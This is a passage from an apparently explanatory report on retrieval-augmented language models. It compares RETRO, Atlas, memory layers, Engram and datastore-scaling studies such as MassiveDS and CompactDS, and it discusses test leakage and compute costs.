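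Izacard and colleagues trained the retriever and the language model together, again by filling in blanks. For each retrieved passage, they measured how probable the correct text was when the model was given only that passage. They then trained the retriever to favor the passages that made the correct text most probable. Joint pretraining took 10,000 steps, which added little to the compute already used to train T5. The index held about 37 million passages from Wikipedia and 350 million from the wider web.

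The comparison with PaLM is not quite like for like. PaLM received the 64 examples in its prompt, while Izacard and colleagues fine-tuned Atlas on them. However, their tests on a 3-billion-parameter version show that fine-tuning can't explain the result by itself:

| Version of the 3-billion-parameter model | Natural Questions, 64 examples |
|---|---|
| Closed-book | 6.5% |
| Retrieval added only at fine-tuning | 9.0% |
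| Pretrained with a fixed retriever | 39.9% |
| Pretrained jointly with the retriever | 45.0% |

Retrieval helped little when it was introduced only during fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came from pretraining with a fixed retriever, so Izacard and colleagues concluded that the main effect was on the language model, which learned to use the retrieved text.

A large model could do some of this without special training. Izacard and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers gave Gopher 15 examples and 50 passages from Google Search for each question. The best version scored 38.4% but needed 450 forward passes per question. Atlas, a model 25 times smaller, scored 38.7% with the same number of examples and passages.

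Some larger models had a large advantage over Atlas on other tests. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and mathematics. With five examples per subject, Atlas scored 47.9%, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3, 60.0% for Gopher and 67.5% for Chinchilla. Atlas had beaten Chinchilla by 7 points on Natural Questions with about a fourteenth of the training compute, but it trailed Chinchilla by almost 20 points on MMLU. Retrieval did help on MMLU, raising the 11-billion-parameter model's score by 7.3 points over a closed-book T5 in a simpler version of the test. But exam questions often require reasoning that no passage supplies, and Gopher and Chinchilla kept their lead.

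### Copies of the test text

A retrieval database of trillions of tokens may contain text from the test used to evaluate the model. Closed-book models can also memorize test text that leaks into their training data, but a retrieval model can look it up word for word.

Borgeaud and colleagues took precautions. They removed the Wikitext-103 test articles from their Wikipedia data, along with any training document that closely resembled a test document. Even so, the results on Wikitext-103 were suspiciously good. For this experiment, they added retrieval to a small model and changed only the datastore at test time:

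| Datastore | Tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22.96 |
| Wikipedia | 4 billion | 18.97 |
| 1% of DeepMind's full collection | 18 billion | 20.33 |
| 10% of the collection | 179 billion | 14.95 |
| The full collection | 1.8 trillion | 3.92 |

A perplexity of 3.92 means that the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among about four equally likely tokens. Borgeaud and colleagues attribute this partly to overlap that their filter missed. People copy and adapt Wikipedia articles across the web, so removing the original articles does not remove all of their text.

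Borgeaud and colleagues also devised a way to measure leakage from the training data. For each 64-token chunk of test text, they found the ten nearest training chunks and measured the longest run of tokens it shared with any of them. They then recalculated the scores using only chunks below a given level of overlap. RETRO benefited more from overlap than the closed-book models did, but it still beat them on chunks whose longest shared run was no more than 8 tokens. The researchers concluded that leakage accounted for only a modest part of the gain, and that RETRO could generalize from what it retrieved.

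Their results on new text suggest that the effect was larger than that. They also tested the models on 23 Wikipedia articles that people had written or heavily edited in September 2021, after DeepMind had collected its data. Here are the bits per byte for C4 and for those articles:

| Closed-book / RETRO parameters | C4, closed-book | C4, RETRO | New articles, closed-book | New articles, RETRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
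| 132M / 172M | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 368M / 425M | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| 1.3B / 1.5B | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 7.0B / 7.5B | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

On the new articles, retrieval improved the scores by 6% to 7%, less than half as much as on C4. The saving in parameters shrank even more. RETRO with 172 million parameters did slightly worse than a closed-book model with 368 million, and RETRO with 1.5 billion did slightly worse than one with 7 billion. On this nearly leak-free text, retrieval therefore reduced the parameters needed by less than a factor of five, and by less than a factor of about two for the smallest model. The factor of 10 doesn't carry over to these articles, although 23 articles are a small sample and a datastore will naturally help less with recent events.

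The effect of datastore size on C4 also suggests that the gains come largely from near-copies. For the largest RETRO, the first 360 billion tokens of datastore lowered the score by 0.04, and going from 900 billion to 1.75 trillion lowered it by another 0.05. Near-copies would produce this kind of gain, roughly proportional to the number of tokens, because each added page has about the same chance of matching a test page. If retrieval mainly supplied general knowledge, each doubling should bring diminishing returns.

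Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, rebuilt the 425-million-parameter RETRO, trained it on open data and examined its loss on individual tokens. Retrieval reduced the loss by 11% overall, 42% on GitHub code and 3% on Wikipedia. They then grouped the test tokens by overlap, meaning the number of consecutive tokens, ending with the one in question, that also appeared in a retrieved neighbor. The loss on tokens with an overlap of five was 6% of the loss on tokens with no overlap. Almost the entire gain from retrieval came from tokens that the model could copy from a neighbor, and retrieval made predictions slightly worse on balance for tokens with no overlap.

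Norlund and colleagues found that even very short runs of shared tokens reduced the loss. This undermines the 8-token cutoff, because a chunk whose longest shared run is 8 tokens can contain several shorter ones. *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2023) supports their finding, reporting that the benefit of retrieval tracked the number of shared tokens more closely than the similarity of the vectors that RETRO searches by.

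Norlund and colleagues used a small model and 52 billion tokens of data, about 2.5% of what DeepMind used. They had no separately trained closed-book model, so they used their RETRO with the retrieval layers removed. This substitution is probably harmless, since Borgeaud and colleagues had found almost no difference between the two.

### When copying is the right thing to do

Given the first 100 digits of pi, DeepMind's 7-billion-parameter closed-book model produced two more correct digits and then went wrong. RETRO found the digits in its datastore and continued correctly. This shows that retrieval can help someone who wants the digits of pi, but it is no evidence of how well a model predicts unfamiliar text.

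Norlund and colleagues' method can't separate these cases. When a system correctly takes Roosevelt's date of birth from a biography, every token of the date overlaps with the retrieved text. Some of RETRO's successes on the new Wikipedia articles also involve this overlap. One article described the 2021 final of the Irish football championship, in which Tyrone played. Borgeaud and colleagues found that a neighbor about the 2018 championship made the name "Tyrone" much easier to predict because it mentioned the team. Norlund and colleagues would correctly count that as copying, but the neighbor was about a different match. Their result is good evidence against the idea that RETRO used passages to predict words the passages didn't contain, but weaker evidence against retrieval as a way to look up facts.

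Atlas provides a cleaner test of lookup. Izacard and colleagues collected questions whose answers had changed between 2017 and 2020, such as which football club Theo Walcott played for (Arsenal, then Everton). They fine-tuned Atlas on the 2017 answers and gave it a 2017 index of Wikipedia, and it got 57.7% of the 2017 answers right. When they swapped in the 2020 index without further training, Atlas got 53.1% of the 2020 answers right and only 10.2% of the 2017 ones. A closed-book T5 of the same size scored 12.1% on the 2017 answers and 2.9% on the 2020 ones. Leaked answers would not have helped, because the right answer depended on which index the system was using.

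Leakage also had little effect on Atlas's MMLU score. Izacard and colleagues estimated that 2.8% of the questions appeared in their index, and removing the suspect passages lowered the score from 56.4% to 55.8%.

The claim holds for factual questions whose answers are in the datastore. REALM and Atlas beat closed-book models more than 30 times their size on such questions, though only models of that time. For predicting text in general, retrieval seems to match a model perhaps two to five times larger, with a bigger gain where the datastore holds near-copies of the text and almost none on mathematics. Even the smaller gain would be valuable, but ordinary scaling could achieve it too. This fits better with the view that retrieval extends what parameters can do than with the view that it fills a gap they can't close.

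It is less clear that RETRO freed any room in its weights. With retrieval switched off, it predicted text about as well as a closed-book model of similar size. Its weights had apparently stored about as much as usual, and the datastore added to that. In *More Room for Language*, Samuel, Charpentier and Wold (2024) found a division of labor between weights and retrieval under artificial conditions. They trained small models, of up to 98 million parameters, to fill in blanks in a text while reading a paraphrase of the complete text, which amounts to a nearly perfect retriever. They then tested the models without retrieval.

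The largest model scored 41.5 on one test of stored facts, compared with 53.6 for a model trained without retrieval. It did slightly better on syntax, but its accuracy at predicting the last word of a long passage was 37.5%, down from 46.0%, perhaps because it had learned to rely on the paraphrase more than on the passage itself. When Samuel and colleagues replaced half the paraphrases with unrelated text, the score for stored facts rose to 49.1. Training seems to leave facts out of a model's weights only to the extent that retrieval reliably supplies them, and RETRO's neighbors were much less reliable than a paraphrase of the answer.

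## Why retrieval-trained architectures did not replace ordinary language models

After DeepMind published RETRO, developers mostly went on training ordinary language models and added retrieval afterwards. Some engineers could see no reason for anyone to run a language model without retrieval, since RETRO seemed to match models many times its size and searching a large datastore took little computing power compared with running a large network. Asai, Zhong and colleagues argued in *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval* (2024) that retrieval-augmented models should replace closed-book ones, but acknowledged that few people had adopted them outside tasks such as question answering. They noted that recent work had moved away from special architectures and towards placing retrieved text in the prompt of a finished model.

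Developers of the leading closed models publish little about their architectures, so outsiders can't rule out that some of these models use retrieval during pretraining. The public evidence consists of experiments on smaller models and obstacles that researchers have reported.

### Two direct tests

DeepMind released neither RETRO's code nor its weights. Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023), in *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?*, therefore rebuilt it from scratch in four sizes. Each RETRO had a closed-book twin with the same main network, training text and number of training steps. The datastore was the training text itself, 330 billion tokens, so neither twin had access to more information than the other. Perplexity on held-out text was as follows:

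| Parameters | Closed-book | RETRO | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148M | 17.76 | 12.99 | 27% |
| 410M | 13.18 | 10.06 | 24% |
| 1.5B | 10.18 | 8.10 | 20% |
| 9.5B | 7.86 | 6.72 | 15% |

RETRO with 1.5 billion parameters came close to the closed-book model with 9.5 billion. But the gain from retrieval shrank as the models grew, whereas DeepMind had reported that it stayed constant.

Better prediction did little for RETRO's scores on other tasks. On nine standard tests given without examples, the largest RETRO averaged 60.5% and a closed-book model of the same size averaged 60.0%. RETRO was ahead on three of the tests and behind on five. On two of those three, the closed-book model scored about as well as guessing, and without those two, RETRO's average would have been 0.6 points lower than the closed-book model's. *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* concludes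 that RETRO is clearly better on knowledge-intensive tests and level on the rest, but the paper's results for the largest models are weaker than that. The paper lists HellaSwag as one of two knowledge-intensive tests, and there RETRO led by 4.9 points at the smallest size but trailed by 1.7 at the largest.

RETRO did have a clear advantage on questions that require looking something up. For these, Wang and colleagues built a variant called RETRO++, which places the best passage in the prompt and sends the others through RETRO's encoder. They fine-tuned each model on the task and measured the percentage of correct answers:

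| Model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 36.1 | 45.1 |
| Ordinary model with retrieved text in the prompt | 50.9 | 60.9 |
| RETRO, all passages through the encoder | 40.9 | 59.9 |
| RETRO++ | 54.1 | 66.7 |

RETRO++ scored highest, but most of its improvement over the closed-book model didn't require its architecture. On Natural Questions, the gain was 18 points for RETRO++ and 14.8 for an ordinary model with retrieved text in its prompt. RETRO's method of reading passages, used alone, scored lower than putting the passages in the prompt on both tests.

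Largely the same group then tried the method on a much bigger model in *InstructRetro* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2023). They took an ordinary model with 43 billion parameters, already trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, and added RETRO's extra layers, which brought it to 48 billion parameters. They then trained it with retrieval on another 100 billion tokens, and trained a control model on the same extra text without retrieval. Retrieval increased the total GPU time by only 2.58%, compared with about 25% for RETRO++, which had used retrieval from the start. They repeated this with smaller models and found that a model with retrieval could match the perplexity of an ordinary model four times larger. This time the gain did not shrink between 8 billion and 48 billion parameters.

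The next stage was instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good responses. Searching the datastore for passages to go with these examples would have returned mostly irrelevant text, so the researchers switched off the retrieval encoder for this stage. They then tested both models on eight sets of questions, with relevant passages in the prompt. On average, the retrieval-trained model scored 6% higher than the control in relative terms with the encoder on, and 7% higher with it off.

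The encoder therefore added nothing once training was over, although the comparison slightly favored leaving it off because the model had been instruction-tuned without it. Pretraining with retrieval seems to have made the model better at using whatever text is in its prompt, since the improvement was between 6% and 11% on the six tests that come with the passage to read, but 5% and 0.3% on the two that required a search. Without the encoder, it was an ordinary 43-billion-parameter model that worked with in-context retrieval like any other.

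### Causes with good evidence

The best-supported explanation is that in-context retrieval provides most of the benefit and works with any model that has already been trained. A company can add its own documents to a model it can access only through a developer's API, because the passages are just part of the prompt. Adding RETRO's extra layers to a model requires access to its weights and further training, and this has to be repeated for each new model. Asai and colleagues wrote that this need to modify and retrain the model probably limits adoption.

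In-context retrieval was unreliable at first, though. When Wang and colleagues added a passage from RETRO's datastore before each question given to an ordinary model without fine-tuning, accuracy fell to around 24.5%. They suspected that irrelevant text was influencing the model's answers too much. In 2023 this was a good argument for training with retrieval, but instruction tuning weakened it. After both models were instruction-tuned, RETRO++ scored 31.2% on Natural Questions without task-specific training, and the ordinary model with retrieved text scored 29.8%.

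The gains were also confined to some tasks, the first of three obstacles that Asai and colleagues named. Retrievers find text that resembles the query, which usually works for factual questions. For reasoning problems, the most similar text may not help, and retrieval had brought only marginal gains. A developer of a general-purpose model would have had to rebuild the architecture for one group of tasks that a prompt could already help with.

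In-context retrieval, which puts retrieved passages in a finished model's prompt, connects the retriever and the model only shallowly. The model may ignore the passages, or irrelevant ones may mislead it. These weaknesses are a good reason to want a better method, but they can't explain why developers preferred in-context retrieval.

The third obstacle is infrastructure. Asai and colleagues pointed out that developers of ordinary models had mature free software for spreading training across many GPUs, while those who wanted to train with a large index had no equivalent. Without careful optimization, searching billions of vectors could take hundreds of GPUs or a prohibitive amount of memory.

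Index size on its own is a weaker explanation. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud et al.) reports a 93-terabyte index for DeepMind's full datastore. That is about 3.3 kilobytes for each 64-token chunk, most of it presumably for the vector, since the text takes only a few hundred bytes. But vectors compress well. The index for *InstructRetro* covered 19 billion chunks, about two-thirds as many as DeepMind's, and a single server could search it in 4 milliseconds per chunk.

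The amount of training required doesn't explain much either. Borgeaud and his co-authors also added retrieval to already trained models by freezing their weights and training only the new layers, which held less than 10% of the weights in the 7-billion-parameter model. This took 3% as many training sequences as the original run, and the results came close to those of a RETRO trained from scratch.

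The smaller inconveniences may have mattered more. None is hard to solve, but an ordinary model avoids them all. RETRO's training relied on neighbors found in advance, so a developer who later changed the datastore or how the text was divided would have to repeat much of the search. RETRO also searches only after a complete chunk of 64 tokens, and many questions are shorter than that. Wang and colleagues had to pad short prompts with blank tokens so that retrieval could start.

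### More speculative causes

Longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) probably reduced RETRO's appeal. RETRO could draw on about 8,000 tokens of retrieved text, four times what its own window could hold. As windows grew, ordinary models could read that much text directly. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but also with instruction tuning being the cause. Long prompts also have drawbacks, as Asai and colleagues noted, because they take more computation and models can overlook large parts of them.

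Habit and investment are other plausible causes. Labs had spent years tuning their software and hardware for ordinary transformers, and any new architecture had to beat the next ordinary model as well as the current one. Models have since learned through reinforcement learning to run their own web searches, which further reduces the need for built-in retrieval.

Retrieval may also have entered pretraining in a form that outsiders can't see. A model trained like InstructRetro looks ordinary once its encoder is removed. Asai and colleagues described an even simpler method, in which developers place related documents next to each other in the training text. This teaches a model to use related passages in its prompt and requires no change to the architecture. It is unknown whether any leading lab does this.

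### Training a model to look facts up

RETRO's weights seem to have stored about as many facts as usual, despite the datastore. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, set out to prevent that. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model goes through the training text and marks facts about particular people, places and things. In "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769", it inserts a query for Napoleon's birth date and the value that the query should return, just before the date itself.
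2. The same facts go into a database. Wikipedia, at about 3 billion tokens, yielded 54.6 million of them.
3. The new model trains on the marked text, but the loss leaves out the returned values. The model therefore learns to write the query and to use the result, and gets no reward for predicting the result itself.
4. When the finished model writes a query, the system finds the closest match in the database and inserts the value. If nothing matches well enough, the lookup fails visibly.

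The largest model had 382 million parameters. Zhao and colleagues compared it with a twin that had trained on the same text without queries, and with Meta's Llama 2, which has 7 billion parameters. FactScore is the share of claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supports, and T-REx asks the model to complete factual statements. All scores are percentages:

| Model | FactScore | T-REx | PopQA, rare facts |
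|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 382M | 14.0 | 52.0 | 22.7 |
| Limited-memory, 382M | 31.9 | 58.1 | 50.8 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 34.0 | 60.5 | 29.2 |

Zhao and colleagues' model scored about two points below Llama 2 on the first two tests and far above it on the third, although they wrote that it matched Llama 2 in factual precision. On five tests of general language understanding, it did about as well as its ordinary counterpart.

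With the database disconnected, its T-REx score fell to 38.5%, compared with the twin's 52.0%, so the method keeps facts out of the weights, though not all of them. Zhao and colleagues also found that perplexity improved steadily as they moved a larger share of the marked facts into the database, which suggests that not having to memorize those facts helped the model learn other things.

The comparison with in-context retrieval is less one-sided. An older model, GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, received four Wikipedia articles for each question. It beat a limited-memory model of the same size on T-REx by 75.8% to 58.7%, probably because that test takes its statements directly from Wikipedia. The limited-memory model won on the other two tests. However, the limited-memory method covers only facts that fit the pattern of a name, an attribute and a value, and nobody has yet shown that it works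 for large models.

### Lookup tables inside the network

Other researchers have put the lookup inside the network. In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) replaced the feed-forward network in up to three of a transformer's blocks with a shared table of learned key and value vectors. At each token, the model produces a query vector, finds the few keys that match it best, and takes a weighted average of their values. It doesn't use the rest of the table, so a larger table adds almost no computation.

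Comparing every query with millions of keys would still be slow. Berges and colleagues used a solution from *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019). The model stores two lists of 1,024 half-keys, and any half-key from the first list combined with any from the second counts as a key, which gives just over a million keys. The model splits the query in two, finds the best candidates for each half in the corresponding list, and then compares the query only with combinations of those candidates.

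A model with 1.3 billion ordinary parameters and a table of 128 billion more approached Llama 2 7B on factual questions, though Llama 2 had used ten times as much training compute. Models with tables also beat mixtures of experts. In one comparison, a model with a table scored 28.1 on TriviaQA, while a mixture of experts with more total parameters scored 19.9.

Berges and colleagues also explained why memory layers had been rare, and their account is the best evidence that existing hardware and software can hold an architecture back. A memory layer spends most of its time moving data in and out of memory, but developers had optimized their hardware and software for arithmetic. The researchers' own code reached more than seven times the memory bandwidth of the standard software. Because the layers were slow, few people worked on improving them, and the field preferred mixtures of experts,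 which are more like ordinary networks.

DeepSeek's version, Engram, avoids the search altogether. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, described the steps:

1. Take the last two tokens and the last three, ignoring differences such as capital letters. At the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales", these might be "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales".
2. Put each sequence through several fixed formulas, called hash functions, which turn it into row numbers in a large table.
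3. Fetch the vectors in those rows, which the model has learned in training.
4. Scale the result by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the wider context, so that an unsuitable vector has little effect.
5. Add it to the information that the network is already processing.

The row numbers depend only on the text, so the computer can fetch the vectors before the network needs them. The table can therefore sit in ordinary computer memory, which is cheaper and more plentiful than the memory on a GPU. A table with 100 billion parameters slowed the system by at most 2.8%.

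Cheng and colleagues compared two models with 26.7 billion parameters each, 3.8 billion of them active for each token. The first was a mixture of experts that chose among 72 experts, and the second replaced 17 of those with a table of 5.7 billion parameters. Both trained on 262 billion tokens. The model with the table scored 60.4% on MMLU, compared with 57.4% for the other, and 55.9% on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, compared with 50.9%. But it gained only 1.9 points on TriviaQA and 0.2 on PopQA, which test factual recall most directly.

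The lookup table helped more with reasoning than with facts. Cheng and colleagues think this is because ordinary models use their early layers to work out what familiar phrases refer to. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, a model took about six layers to recognize "Diana, Princess of Wales." With the table doing some of this work, the fifth layer of the new model resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the mixture of experts, which left more layers for other tasks, such as reasoning.

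The table also stored facts. When Cheng and colleagues switched it off, the model kept only 29% to 44% of its scores on factual tests, compared with 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. Some of that loss may come from removing a part that the rest of the network had learned to depend on. Since factual scores had barely risen with the table added, it was probably storing many facts that the missing experts would otherwise have held.

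A table can replace only part of the network. In smaller experiments with a fixed total number of parameters, models did best when the table had 20% to 25% of the parameters that are inactive for any one token. Giving it much more made the model worse, because too few experts remained to do the computation. When Cheng and colleagues instead kept the network fixed and enlarged only the table, up to about 13 billion parameters, the loss fell by a steady amount each time the table grew by the same factor. The extension reading predicts this kind of smooth trend.

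These tables count as parameters because training sets their numbers, which then stay fixed. Both groups include them in their models' totals. A model with Engram or memory layers is therefore still closed-book, even if its table sits outside the GPU, and the counting argument about facts and bits still applies to it. A limited-memory model, by contrast, offloads facts to a database of readable text that it queries, so an operator can correct or remove a fact by editing one entry. Engram does not allow this, because its rows are lists of numbers and unrelated phrases can share a row.

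## Adding ever larger datastores to finished models

Most developers add retrieval to a model they have already trained, so they need to know how much a bigger datastore improves such a model. They couldn't learn this from RETRO's tests, in which Borgeaud and colleagues used their trillion-token datastore only to measure text prediction and switched to Wikipedia for answering questions. In *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, Shao, He and colleagues (2024) built an open datastore of similar size, called MassiveDS, and tested it on questions and exams, using ordinary models with in-context retrieval.

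### How the MassiveDS study worked

MassiveDS contains 1.44 trillion tokens from eight domains. General web pages make up 83%, and the rest is scientific papers (98 billion tokens), code (53 billion), encyclopedia articles (32 billion), books (26 billion), question-and-answer forums (20 billion), mathematics (14 billion) and biomedical articles (6.5 billion).

To measure the effect of size, Shao and colleagues had to compare datastores of seven sizes, from 1% of the text to all of it, with several random samples at each size. Building a separate index for every sample would have cost far too much. They changed the order of the steps so that they had to index the text only once:

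1. Cut all the text into passages of at most 256 words and embed each one with the retriever, a network called Contriever with 177 million parameters.
2. For each test question, find the 1,000 passages that match it best.
3. Remove near-duplicates and passages that closely resemble the test question.
4. To imitate a datastore a tenth of the size, keep each remaining passage with a probability of 10%.
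5. Put the three best survivors in the prompt, with the best one nearest the question.

Searching the full datastore and then sampling from the results produces the same three passages as sampling first, because the best matches in a random tenth of the datastore are the highest-ranked passages that the sample keeps. The method fails only when fewer than three candidates remain after sampling. With 1,000 candidates, that happens about 0.3% of the time at the smallest datastore size and almost never at the others. Searching first cut the computation by more than a factor of ten.

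### Results by task

Here are the scores for Llama 2 7B, in percent. MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions from medical exams.

| Test | Closed-book | Wikipedia only | All of MassiveDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.1 | 72.6 | 77.0 |
| Natural Questions | 26.6 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| MMLU | 45.8 | 48.3 | 49.3 |
| MedQA | 36.6 | 38.5 | 39.4 |

Retrieval helped most on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which test factual recall. With fewer than 100 billion tokens to search, Llama 2 7B beat both Llama 2 13B and the newer Llama 3 8B on these tests when the other two models had no retrieval. On MMLU, all three Llama models improved as the datastore grew, but retrieval never raised a smaller model's score above a larger one's. Results on MedQA were mixed, and only Llama 2 7B, the weakest of the three, gained much.

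Retrieval also seems to help on the exams only once a model has a certain level of ability. Pythia, an older family of open models, scored close to chance on MMLU and MedQA even at 12 billion parameters, and retrieval made little difference. OLMo models, which had trained on more and better text, gained from retrieval on both. The two families did about equally well on the factual tests for the same compute, so Shao and colleagues concluded that models learn to pull a fact out of a passage early in training.

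The Wikipedia column shows that a datastore's contents matter as well as its size. A copy of Wikipedia with about 2 billion words helped as much on Natural Questions as all 1.44 trillion tokens of MassiveDS. This is a special case, because people took the answers to Natural Questions from Wikipedia. But it suggests that scores rose with size because a larger sample is more likely to include the right article. A random tenth of MassiveDS contains only about a tenth of the Wikipedia articles.

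Text prediction also improved, with no sign of levelling off, and Llama 2 7B with all of MassiveDS beat the closed-book 13B model. As with RETRO, near-copies of the text to be predicted accounted for much of the gain. The gain shrank as Shao and colleagues filtered out overlapping passages more strictly, but some of it remained even after they removed every passage that shared eight consecutive words with that text. Filtering hardly affected results on Natural Questions.

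### A smaller datastore for harder exams

Shao and colleagues suspected that retrieval did little for MMLU partly because MassiveDS lacked textbooks. Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested that idea in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* with CompactDS, a datastore about a third the size of MassiveDS. They filtered 894 billion words of web text for quality and educational value, and kept 172 billion. They added educational material from PDFs, along with papers, mathematics, books and forums, for a total of 380 billion words.

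They also searched in two stages. The first used compressed vectors to find up to 1,000 candidates quickly, and the second reranked them with a much larger embedding model. The table gives scores for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B with ten passages in the prompt. MMLU Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten answer choices, MATH contains competition problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions designed to be hard to answer with a web search.

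| Test | 8B, closed-book | 8B, CompactDS | 70B, closed-book | 70B, CompactDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 60.2 | 66.8 | 74.7 | 78.6 |
| MMLU Pro | 39.8 | 53.1 | 57.8 | 65.4 |
| MATH | 46.9 | 55.9 | 72.3 | 77.0 |
| GPQA, physics | 26.7 | 29.4 | 64.2 | 62.0 |

With CompactDS, the 8B model gained 6.4 points across all MMLU subjects, compared with 3.5 for Llama 2 7B with MassiveDS. The 8B model still scored below the 70B model without retrieval in all four groups of subjects. On MMLU Pro, retrieval closed about three-quarters of the gap between the 8B and 70B models.

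The newer model accounts for part of the improvement. When Lyu and colleagues gave the same 8B model passages from MassiveDS, it scored 64.7% on the science and mathematics subjects, accounting for two-thirds of the improvement. But the missing textbooks also seem to have mattered. Educational text alone raised the 8B model's score on MMLU Pro to 47.4%, while Wikipedia raised it only to 41.9%.

Leaked test questions are a concern here too. Lyu and colleagues removed paragraphs from CompactDS if they overlapped heavily with a test question. For paragraphs retrieved from Google, they used a stricter rule and removed any that shared 13 consecutive words with the question. This lowered the MMLU Pro score from 46.4% to 42.8%. CompactDS might lose some of its gain under the stricter rule, and the use of different rules makes its lead over Google (55.1% to 51.3% on average) less convincing.

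Better ranking of the passages could raise scores further. When Lyu and colleagues used the correct answers to pick the three most helpful of 100 retrieved passages, the 8B model slightly outscored the closed-book 70B model on average. This is an optimistic upper bound, because some of the chosen passages will have led the model to the right option by luck.

### Stronger models gain less from documents

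The gains in the table are smaller for the 70B model than for the 8B model, and retrieval lowered the 70B model's GPQA scores in all three sciences. *RAG in the Wild* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) also found that MassiveDS mainly helped smaller models.

Models trained to reason at length before answering are even harder to improve with retrieval. In *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026) found that documents from CompactDS gave ordinary instruction-tuned models modest gains but often did little for their reasoning counterparts, or even lowered their scores. As an exception, Lyu and colleagues had raised the score of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, from 58.1% to 63.1% on a subset of GPQA.

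Wu and colleagues think that on difficult problems these models often lack an idea of what to try next, which few web pages supply. They therefore built a datastore of procedures by having QwQ-32B break published reasoning traces from other models into 32 million pairs, each with a small question and a short description of how to solve it. When a model starts on a new problem, a prompt makes it write a search query for a similar, simpler problem. The system inserts a matching procedure into the model's reasoning, and the model continues from there. The model makes several attempts with different procedures, and the system favors the shorter ones, on the theory that longer reasoning is a sign of uncertainty.

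This improved accuracy by 19.5% over a single method without retrieval, averaged over three models and six sets of mathematics, science and coding problems. Much of that gain came from making more attempts and choosing among them. The improvement was 8.9% over a baseline that did the same without retrieval, which is a better estimate of the datastore's contribution. Larger and more varied datastores helped more, as expected under the extension reading. But other models had to produce the traces first, so this datastore contains the results of a lot of earlier computation.

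### More answers, but more to search through

In *Less LLM, More Documents*, Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025) split 264 million web pages into 12 equal parts and gave five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, between one and 12 parts to search. With two parts, the 4B model caught up with an 8B model that had only one, on both Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The smallest model needed six to ten parts to catch up with the next size up.

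As the collection grew, the retrieved passages contained the right answer more often, but the models did not get better at using it. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from retrieving the right answer more often. Improvements became hard to detect beyond about five parts, although researchers disagree about where such gains level off.

Adding text that does not contain the answer lowers the score instead. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BM25 Wins at Scale* with 500 questions about a fictional company's documents. They kept the relevant documents fixed and added others, increasing the total from 1,144 to 511,959. The score fell from 74.7% to 50.5% with BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by keywords, and from 58.1% to 29.9% with a retriever that compares vectors. An agent that explored the files with search commands had the highest score at first, 77.4%, but fell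 to 30.7%. Even on the smallest collection, it used 39 times as many tokens per question as BM25.

A growing datastore is more likely to contain the answer, but the few passages that fit in the prompt must be chosen from a larger pool. In the MassiveDS experiments, the first effect was stronger. If the answer a company needs is in a single internal document, adding more files may only make that document harder to find.

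### What indexing and pretraining cost

The strongest argument for large datastores is that building them takes little compute. Pretraining takes about 6 × N × D operations, for forward and backward passes through the full language model. Indexing needs only a forward pass through the much smaller retriever, so Shao and colleagues counted it as 2 × (parameters in the retriever) × R, where R is the number of tokens in the datastore.

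Training a 7-billion-parameter model takes 42 billion operations per token, about 120 times the 0.35 billion needed to index a token.

Pythia makes a good worked example because all its models trained on the same 300 billion tokens. Shao and colleagues found that the 1-billion-parameter model matched the 12-billion-parameter one on TriviaQA and Natural Questions when it could search 100 billion tokens. The costs are:

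| Item | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training Pythia 12B | 6 × 12 billion × 300 billion | 2.2 × 10²² |
| Training Pythia 1B | 6 × 1 billion × 300 billion | 1.8 × 10²¹ |
| Indexing 100 billion tokens | 2 × 177 million × 100 billion | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ |

The small model and its datastore together took about a twelfth of the large model's compute, so the compute multiplier on these tests is about 12. Indexing accounts for only 2% of the smaller total. Indexing all of MassiveDS would still take only 5.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP. With more text to search, the small model outperformed the large one.

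Shao and colleagues made this comparison across four Pythia models and two OLMo models, at many stages of training and with datastores of different sizes. They plotted each score against the total compute for training and indexing, then drew compute-optimal curves through the best scores at each budget. On the factual tests, the curve with retrieval was higher at every budget.

The curves are approximate because training a new model for every budget was too expensive. Shao and colleagues instead used copies that the developers had saved partway through longer training runs. These tend to score lower than a model whose training was planned to end at that point. This affects models both with and without retrieval.

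### What it costs to answer a question

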